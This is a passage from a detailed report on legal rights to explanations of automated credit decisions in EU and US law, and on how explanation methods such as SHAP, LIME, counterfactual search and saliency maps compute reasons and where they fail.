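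The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the real process, as it does in the American rule that reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used that data. The Court held in a binding judgment that a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The CFPB had said something similar, but only in a circular that it later withdrew.

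In the Court's view, a company doesn't meet its duty to explain a decision merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This protects people from companies that use mathematics to obscure the reason for a decision, but it also leaves someone like CK, who could hire an expert, without a firm claim to the material the expert would need.

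The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, in which Dun & Bradstreet tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. With the invented numbers, the company could write that she would have passed if her address had scored 40 instead of 20, since her total would then have been about 54. CK would learn that her address was the problem without the company having to disclose the weights. An answer calculated with equal weights would fail this test, because equal weights would give her a passing score without any change to her data.

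This is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, proposed later in 2017 that companies could offer counterfactuals without revealing how their models work. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, cites their proposal and calls information about such variations a good method.

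However, counterfactuals don't always meet the Court's standard. Any change to Alice's data has the same effect at the Old Boys' Club Bank as at the bank that checks credit first, although only one of them refused her because of her credit. If "actually applied" means what it appears to mean, each bank must tell Alice which procedure it used, and she can't learn this from a list of changes that would have helped her. The company may also be free to choose which changes to mention, and could choose a minor one. The Court wrote only that counterfactuals could be enough in a case like CK's, so a national court can ask for more.

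The judgment covers decisions within Article 22, and some scholars remain cautious even about these. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in an AI law journal, still described the existence of a true right to explanation in the GDPR as contested. After the ruling, it is easier to dispute how detailed an explanation must be than whether people have a right to one.

### Checking the answer without seeing the trade secret

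The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check the company's account because otherwise, it wrote, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. The CJEU addressed this concern in several steps.

Article 15 separately entitles CK to a copy of her personal data, so she can check what went into the assessment, including whether Dun & Bradstreet has the wrong address. She can also demand the credit profile that the phone company received, if Dun & Bradstreet withheld it. If the two assessments did differ, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the unfavourable one. But the Court did not adopt the Vienna court's proposal that information counts as meaningful only if the person can verify it, so CK has a right to a true explanation but is not guaranteed the evidence to confirm it.

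A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data can't simply refuse to provide one. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The other people's scores on the expert's list would go through the same procedure. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

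Under this procedure, the authority could check the company's explanation as well as weigh interests. The GDPR lets it obtain any information it needs for its tasks. With the formula and CK's data, it could recalculate her score and compare the result with what the company told her. The judgment does not require this test, though, and many authorities would need outside experts to run it.

A blog post on European consumer law, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), welcomes the ruling as a first step, since credit agencies had refused to disclose how they weigh data. It notes that consumers still can't get that information directly. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the trade association for financial service providers a circular about people's right to information on their credit scores.

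CK's case went back to Vienna because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. By then, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first ruled that she had not received a proper explanation.

### A possible change to Article 22

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22. On 19 November 2025 it published a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The part about AI became law in July 2026. The other parts are still going through the legislative process, and usd, a German security consultancy, expects agreement in the first half of 2027 in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

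The Commission's original proposal would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. The right to an explanation would be less affected because the CJEU based it on Article 15, but the definition in Article 22 still determines which cases it covers.

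### New rules for consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which replaces an older law on consumer loans, gives borrowers in the EU a more specific right from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8), which Górski calls the central provision for explaining credit scores, applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to have a human review the assessment and the decision.

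The directive avoids two difficulties of the GDPR. It applies when the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender can't escape it by having an employee make the final decision. The consumer also makes her request to the lender, so she need not find out which agency produced her score. This may be awkward for a lender that buys a score without knowing how the agency calculated it, because the lender will have to get an explanation from the agency or rely on a score that it can explain.

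The phrase "effects on the decision" comes close to requiring a lender to give the cause of the decision. A lender that told Marta only that it used a scoring model would explain the logic poorly and would not explain the effects. But the phrase could also mean the effect of the automated processing as a whole, in which case the lender could tell her that her score fell below 600 without giving the factors behind it. The CJEU has not yet settled how much detail the directive requires.

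The directive also restricts what lenders may take into account, which matters for a feature like Marta's university. According to Górski, the assessment must use relevant and accurate information on the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", as far as necessary and proportionate. The default rate of Marta's former fellow students describes other people's finances, though a lender could argue that it predicts her own. Górski notes that researchers have gone much further and experimented with scoring people by their social networks.

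A directive takes effect through national laws. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt theirs, and lenders must follow them from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, a consumer there generally can't rely on the directive against a private lender, because a directive by itself imposes duties only on the state. She would have to rely on the GDPR or older national rules instead.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

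The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for this right. It argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, to explain the decision. If a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, a refused applicant asks the bank for the explanation. She can do so if the bank based its decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers, without first having to prove it, that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

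The system must also be on the list of high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which includes certain systems for hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, critical infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic. Most medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 does not cover them.

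The applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could easily explain the system's role without giving the cause of a refusal. It could truthfully write that the system produces a score and that a loan officer considers it alongside the application. Explaining the main elements may require more. If a score of 580 was the reason for refusal, the score is surely a main element. It is less clear whether the 110 points that Marta lost for her university are another, because they are an element of the score. Article 86 has no equivalent of the words "actually applied" from the CJEU's judgment, although an explanation could hardly be meaningful if it were false.

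The right in Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers an explanation. That seems right for consumer loans but too broad for all credit scoring. Suppose a self-employed baker applies for a business loan, and a loan officer refuses it after weighing the bank's score against her accounts. The directive does not protect her, because it covers only people who borrow for private purposes. The GDPR right may not help either, because the officer did not rely on the score alone. Article 86 could still entitle her to an explanation.

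An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect. It describes the provision as overshadowed by the GDPR right and notes that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 probably adds the most where a human makes a real decision with help from software, because the GDPR right is weakest there. For example, a recruiter might read a software ranking of candidates and then choose whom to interview.

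### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The regulation does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

On the simplest reading, people have had the right since 2 August 2026, the date still given on the website that hosts the text of Article 86. Several guides to the amendments support this reading, though they don't mention Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that everything not yet in force and not postponed begins to apply on 2 August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* treats the general date as unchanged, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus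 AI* (2026) warns against assuming that everything has been postponed.

Others describe the delay more broadly. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's blog post, states that obligations for deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. It makes no exception for Article 86, although it may refer only to the duties in Chapter III.

One could argue from the text that Article 86 starts to apply later, because it covers "high-risk" systems and no system has that legal status yet. Article 6(2), the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. But Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so anyone can check whether a system is listed.

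The second argument is stronger. It rests on Article 111(2), which protects systems already in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the requirements of Chapter III apply, the whole regulation applies to its operators "only if" the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 but is now the date when the postponed requirements apply.

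On a literal reading, a bank that introduced its scoring system in 2025 owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 now, because the system predates 2 December 2027. It would not owe one in 2028 either, unless it had significantly changed the system's design by then. The same is true of every other Annex III system in use today. On this reading, Article 86 would formally apply but would cover almost no decisions. For systems intended for public authorities, both the suppliers and the authorities using them must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

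A court might read the exemption more narrowly. According to the recital, its purpose is to let manufacturers keep selling an unchanged system without new certification. A bank can answer a refused applicant without redesigning its system, so that purpose hardly justifies denying her an answer. But the article exempts operators from "this Regulation", not just from the design requirements, which makes the narrow reading difficult. Until a court decides, a person who wants reasons is safer also citing the GDPR or the credit directive if either covers her case.

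Enforcement of the AI Act is nevertheless beginning. According to Data Protection Report, the national market surveillance authorities that supervise AI systems received their powers on 2 August 2026, though countries must set up their authorities before those powers can be used. A&O Shearman writes that consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the Act since July. Such an action could bring the dispute over Article 86 before a judge.

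### Colorado and California

Two American states have passed rules that reach beyond credit. Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026 and effective in January 2027, requires a plain-language explanation within 30 days. Such an explanation doesn't help if it is false, as Marta's letter was. Lenders must still meet the federal requirement to give accurate reasons.

California's privacy agency issued the state's rules, and businesses that already use automated decision technology must comply from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, they therefore leave out the cases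 of software-assisted human judgment that Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover.

People in California can ask a business what it used the technology for, how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in the decision. The second item goes beyond a general account of the system because it concerns the person's own data. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank holds about its loan applicants. The rules are therefore more likely to help a tenant or a job applicant than Marta.

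### Which laws require the cause, and who can check it

Under all of these laws, the person must rely, at least at first, on the explanation given by the organisation that made the decision. She can compare that explanation with the data on her file, but only someone with legal powers can test it against the model.

| Law | What the person must learn | Does it require the true cause? | Who can check |
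|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons for a credit refusal | Yes | Regulators and courts, with the lender's records |
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Yes, but a "what if" answer may be enough | Data protection authorities and courts, including trade secrets |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | The logic of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | Probably, but the level of detail is unsettled | National authorities and courts |
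| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The role for certain, the cause perhaps | Market surveillance authorities and courts |
| California's privacy rules | How the system processed her data, and how the business used the output | Largely, when software replaces human judgment | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

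## How explanation methods compute a reason

A lender that scores applicants with a large neural network has to compute its reasons for a refusal. Shapley values and LIME produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to the output. Counterfactual search looks for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Saliency maps mark the areas of an image that affect the output most.

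Except for saliency maps, these methods can work from the model's inputs and outputs alone. They run the model on many altered files and record the outputs, much like the test on Marta's file, but they also change several features at once.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method of this kind.

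The calculation needs the model, the applicant's file and a second file for comparison. It starts from the comparison file and replaces its features one by one with the applicant's. After each replacement, it credits any change in the model's output to the feature just replaced. Because this credit depends on the order of the replacements, the calculation averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

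Suppose a model predicts risk from only two features, debt and length of credit history.

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10 | 20 |
| High debt | 30 | 60 |

An applicant with high debt and a short credit history has a risk of 60, and a comparison applicant with low debt and a long history has a risk of 10, which leaves 50 points to divide between debt and history. Changing debt first raises the risk from 10 to 30, so debt gets 20 points and history gets the remaining 30. Changing history first raises the risk from 10 to 20, so history gets 10 points and debt gets 40. Averaged over the two orders, debt gets 30 points and history gets 20.

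The general formula for the share of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The bracket is the change in output when *j* joins *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The shares always add up to the difference between the two outputs.

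The result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. She is 30 points riskier than a person with the same high debt but a long history. Because their debt is the same, debt gets 0 points and history gets all 30. Both calculations are correct, but the earlier one explains why she is riskier than someone with neither problem, while this one explains why she is riskier than someone with the same debt.

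Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 50. If the applicant had low debt, her risk would be 20, and if she had a long history, it would be 30. Either change alone would reverse the decision, yet a lender that gives a single reason would name debt under one comparison and history under the other. The attribution of 0 for debt is especially misleading, since paying off the debt would cut her risk by 40 points. Even the original comparison, which attributes 30 points to debt, understates that reduction.

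Lenders can use one comparison file or several. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill in a feature that the calculation leaves out. If that feature is debt, the calculation could use the debt of one chosen person, the debts of people drawn at random, or the debts of people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features. These three methods can produce different shares.

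The exact calculation also becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Two features have four combinations, and 20 have more than a million. One set of credit data has 652 features, and the number of combinations has 197 digits. SHAP software therefore estimates the values for most large models.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016. It builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to be accurate near one applicant. To do this, it creates many altered versions of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the model's outputs, prioritizing a close fit for the versions most like the real file. LIME reports the weights in this formula as the explanation.

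The debt-and-history model shows the effect of the weighting. If all four possible files count equally, the best-fitting formula gives debt 30 points and history 20, the same as the Shapley values. If instead the applicant's own file counts ten times as much as the file with neither problem, and each file with one problem counts five times as much, the formula gives debt 36 points and history 26. Someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance from the applicant's file, because the model doesn't determine it.

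No weighted sum can match this model exactly, because high debt raises the risk more when the credit history is short. With the second set of weights, the formula predicts a risk of about −3 for a person with neither problem, but the model gives her 10. LIME reports how well its formula fits, so a careful user can see when the fit is poor. LIME also generates its altered files at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different explanations.

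### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation starts with the applicant's file and the decision she wanted. Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed searching for the altered file *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's real file, *x′* is the altered file, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output she needs. The squared term measures how far the model's output for *x′* is from *y′*, and *d* measures how much the file has changed. In practice, the program finds the best *x′* for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats until the output is close enough to *y′*. The result is a small change to the file that produces the desired decision.

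The search needs a common scale to compare a change in income with a change in age. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from the middle value. If incomes typically lie $15,000 from the middle, a raise of $7,500 counts as 0.5. The distance *d* is the sum of these scaled changes. Using this sum tends to favor solutions that alter only a few features.

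In the debt-and-history model, either lower debt or a longer history would be enough. The search returns whichever counts as the smaller change, and the applicant may never hear about the other. Some programs, such as DiCE, look for several different solutions.

The formula can also produce advice to become younger. Górski contrasts this with advice to cancel credit cards, which an applicant can follow. To get achievable advice, the lender must hold constant the features that nobody can change and limit others to one direction, such as a credit history, which can get longer but not shorter within a year. The lender should also rule out unrealistic changes, such as a doubled income, and keep related features consistent. If an applicant pays off half her card balance, the share of her credit limit in use must fall too.

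Even achievable advice can fail if something else changes before the applicant applies again. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders send each counterfactual with an "explanation card" that states when it holds. In their example, which uses a simple model trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice still holds if the applicant saves more or her housing changes, but it is no longer guaranteed to work if she opens a checking account or changes jobs. The lender can work out these conditions from its model.

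### Saliency maps

To make the simplest saliency map for a neural network that detects pneumonia in X-rays, a program calculates the gradient of the network's pneumonia score with respect to each pixel. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raised the score by 0.002, its gradient would be about 0.2. The program ignores the gradient's sign and colors the pixels with the largest gradients most strongly.

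All the gradients come from one backward pass through the network, so the method is fast, but it needs access to the network's internal calculations. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. Marta's score stays the same for all incomes above $35,000, so at $38,000 the gradient for income is zero, although income gave her 200 points. Similarly, a patch of an X-ray can raise the score a lot and still have a gradient near zero if making it slightly brighter would add nothing more.

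Grad-CAM produces a smoother map from larger patterns. Many image networks turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it and adds the grids together. It then discards negative values in the sum and stretches the result over the original image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels may shrink to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The map can show roughly which part of the lung mattered, but not which small mark.

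### From attributions to a notice

A lender needs more than a list of attributions to write a lawful adverse action notice. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the American research organisation FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) divide the work into two steps. The lender identifies the features that drove the model's output, then translates them into reason codes, the short phrases that applicants see. The lender must also add reasons from outside the model, such as a rule that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, because attributions of the model's output will not reveal them.

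*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure combines related features into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and names the factors with the largest values. The lender has to make several choices when using it.

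Sudjianto and Burakov group each applicant's credit card balance, credit limit and utilisation (the balance divided by the limit) into one factor, because replacing only one of them would mean running the model on a file that no applicant could have. Grouping also affects which reason comes first. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of its features. Late payments add 6 points to an applicant's risk, and three measures of card use add 4, 3 and 3. Late payments are the main reason if each feature is counted separately, but card use comes first, with 10 points, if the lender groups its three measures.

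The choice of comparison group can matter even more. The two methods for scorecards in Regulation B allow different groups. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure by using a strong applicant for comparison, at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who barely passed, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval. That seems right, but applicants can barely pass with many different combinations of features.

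Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on five datasets of simulated credit records, comparing 400 refused applicants in each with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 people most similar to each applicant, instead of 50 at random, changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for default risk, which the researchers had written themselves, changed it for only about 7%.

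One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Her case was chosen because the change was large. The figures below are in log odds, a scale on which many credit models add up risk.

| Factor | Against a random selection | Against similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Card use | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
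| Total gap, with smaller factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly selected people also used 53% of their limits on average, so her card use looked normal and her late payment stood out. The similar people had all paid late too, but used only 27% of their limits. Both groups had just passed, so advice to compare her with people near the threshold doesn't settle which reason she should get. Regulation B's wording fits the random group more easily, since it refers to the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

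Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the length of her credit history counted against her in the first comparison. The researchers built the simulated model to treat a short history as less risky when card use is high. A notice with two reasons would have included the length of her credit history. That reason would be faithful to the model but hard to believe, and she might waste time looking for an error in her file.

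Ranking reasons by Shapley value can also leave out the most useful one. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short history and high card use together add 4 units of risk, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The calculation assigns 2 units each to history and card use. A notice that gives the two largest reasons therefore names the late payments and the applications, although correcting the card use alone would remove 4 units. If the lender has the wrong figure for her card use, nothing in the notice prompts her to check it.

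They don't conclude that lenders should simply rank factors by what would happen if each were corrected alone. For the earlier applicant who had both a bankruptcy and no job, that method would give no weight to either problem. A lender could report both kinds of calculation, but the usual short list has no room for two rankings.

Finally, the lender must put the result into words. If the card factor comes first, the notice could say that the applicant's balances are too high, that her limit is too low or that she uses too much of it. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the grouped attribution does not show which of these is right. Blattner and Spiess explain that broad phrases can be easier to understand and help a lender keep details of its model secret. Such phrases also lose information, especially when a lender compresses hundreds of features into four of them.

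### The FinRegLab test

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, tested whether commercial and free explanation tools find the features that matter. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained two simple models with 44 features, one of them a logistic regression, and two complex models with 652 features. They then chose 3,000 applicants whose default risk, as predicted by one of the complex models, was above 10%, and treated them as refused.

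Five companies and four free programs each supplied four features to explain every refusal. Six of the nine used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the six that used SHAP picked the features that raised the applicant's risk most. The other two ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant.

In the first of two main tests, the researchers looked for other applicants with similar values on the four features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. In the second, they changed the four features, in a favorable direction where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. They also ran both tests with four features chosen at random.

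| How the tool chose the four features | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance. On the logistic regression, it reversed more refusals than SHAP, perhaps because a weighted sum can imitate that kind of model well. The ranking may partly explain LIME's poor result, since two of its three entries ranked features by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful. The SHAP entries that did so also performed worse, with 15% to 24% of lookalikes approved. But even the best LIME entry had 20% approved on the complex models, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP entry that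 picked only harmful features.

A tool could pass the lookalike test by naming a feature that is merely correlated with the true cause, because people who resemble each other on one feature often resemble each other on related ones. The researchers therefore also changed the feature most closely correlated with each one that a tool had named. Changing the features named by the better SHAP entries always had a larger effect than changing the correlated ones, but for LIME this was true only 56% of the time on the complex models.

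The 13% in the table is still low. Some applicants were far above the threshold, and in a model with 652 features, a single feature usually has little influence. Four accurate reasons may therefore explain little of why such an applicant was refused.

Different tools also gave different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP entries shared an average of 1.8 out of four features for the same applicant, while two LIME entries shared 0.3. When the researchers counted features of the same kind as a match, such as two measures of loan balance, the better SHAP entries agreed on 2.25 out of four. Grouping a lender's features therefore removes some of the disagreement, but much of it remains.

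The companies had more trouble with a second task, finding a realistic path to approval within a year. The researchers told them which features could change, in which direction, and how much people's records usually changed over 12 months. For the logistic regression, the proposed changes led to approval for 80% of applicants on average. For one of the complex models, they worked for only 36%, even though the average path contained 62 changes. The most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes each, too many to be useful as advice.

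The features given as reasons for a refusal were often different from those an applicant would change to get approved. On the same complex model, the two lists had nothing in common for 37% of applicants. A notice that accurately describes a refusal may therefore be poor advice on getting approved, and lenders that want to provide both reasons and advice will probably need two calculations.

The study compares tools with each other and with chance, but it could not measure how often a tool was right because nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they could not test the wording of notices, which can turn a correct attribution into a vague or false reason.

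The reasons a lender gives may change when it updates its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of a model that predicts credit card defaults, argues that explanations which vary widely after each update could create legal risks for lenders. Stable explanations are useful when the model has hardly changed, but if an update makes the model rely on different features, faithful explanations must change too.

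### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) come closest to giving EU lenders a list of explanation methods that satisfy the law. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and decided which properties each article of the Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of individual decisions, their formula averages the ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averages the three results.

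SHAP scores highest under the formula, with 0.80 out of 1. It gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, where shorter explanations score higher. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, is second with 0.68, and LIME gets 0.40. This order broadly agrees with the FinRegLab results on complex models.

The scores summarize expert opinion, not measurements. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. Moderate changes to the legal weights didn't alter the ranking, but the researchers didn't vary the ratings. They state that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and don't prove that a method complies with the law. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness applies to exact values, which lenders with large models can rarely compute. Even exact values can give debt a share of 0 when paying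 it off would have reversed the refusal.

Averaging the categories causes a more serious problem, because a method that gives false reasons can still score well if those reasons are short and consistent. Suppose a lender blames every refusal on income, as in Marta's letter. The reason never varies, nobody can manipulate it and it names only one factor. With the lowest possible rating for faithfulness and top ratings for everything else, the lender's method would score 0.73, higher than every method on the list except SHAP.

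## Why a computed reason can be wrong or empty

A lender can run several explanation methods on the same refusal to see whether they agree, and often they don't. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method listed the applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another listed it as a reason against.

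The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, in which features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features, and more still on news articles, where every word is a feature. But on photographs divided into large regions, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions almost identically.

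In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 33% of cases, they said they chose an explanation because of the theory behind the method or its publication date. In 32%, they said it matched their intuition better, and in 23%, that LIME or SHAP suited this kind of data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

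An analyst who chooses between explanations by intuition tends to pick the more plausible one, even if it is less faithful to the model. If one method gave Marta's university as the reason and another gave her income, the analyst would probably pick income.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Marta's income has a gradient of zero, but its Shapley value is positive if the calculation compares her with someone who earns $20,000 and gets fewer points. Both numbers are correct. They therefore want researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution, including the comparison file, and they offer a ten-item checklist. That would help an analyst more than an applicant, who receives a few phrases and isn't told what was measured.

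Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. But as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out, methods can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, though disagreement is still a good reason to investigate it.

### Credit that passes to a neighboring feature

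Two methods can make the same mistake when features are correlated. Suppose a model predicts risk from university alone, giving Northfield graduates 60 and Southfield graduates 20. The files also contain income, which the model does not use. Half the applicants went to each university, and 80% of Northfield graduates have low incomes, compared with 20% of Southfield graduates. The model gives a low-income Northfield graduate a risk of 60, which is 20 points above the average.

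To divide those 20 points, a Shapley calculation estimates the output from her income alone. One way is to fill in the missing university from people with similar incomes. Since 80% of low earners went to Northfield, the estimate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so adding income raises it from 40 to 52. Averaging over both orders of adding income and university gives income 6 points and university 14. But the model never uses income, so a notice that named it as a second reason would be false.

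If the calculation fills in the university from applicants drawn at random, income gets 0 points and university gets all 20. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlation can make them disagree even about a feature whose effect the model adds to the effects of the other features.

Random filling can combine values that no real person has, such as a credit card balance of $9,000 and a limit of $500. The model was not trained on such files, so its output for them may be meaningless, but the calculation still uses it.

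Defenders of Shapley values recommend a fixed comparison file. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Wells Fargo, uses one because the calculation then needs only the model's outputs. The calculation also assigns no share to a feature the model ignores. Sudjianto and Burakov caution that the lender may still have chosen the wrong comparison file, even though the shares add up exactly to the difference between its score and the applicant's.

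Grouping correlated features helps too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. But as with the grouped card features, the lender then can't tell which feature in the group counted against the applicant.

### Saliency maps that barely respond to the model

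A saliency map should change if the network behind it changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until no learned weights were left.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the model's layers, as they should. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each step, stayed almost the same, as did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with Grad-CAM. Some other methods gave mixed results. With several blocks of layers randomized, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the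 original. A viewer who saw only the strength of the colors could easily miss the change in signs.

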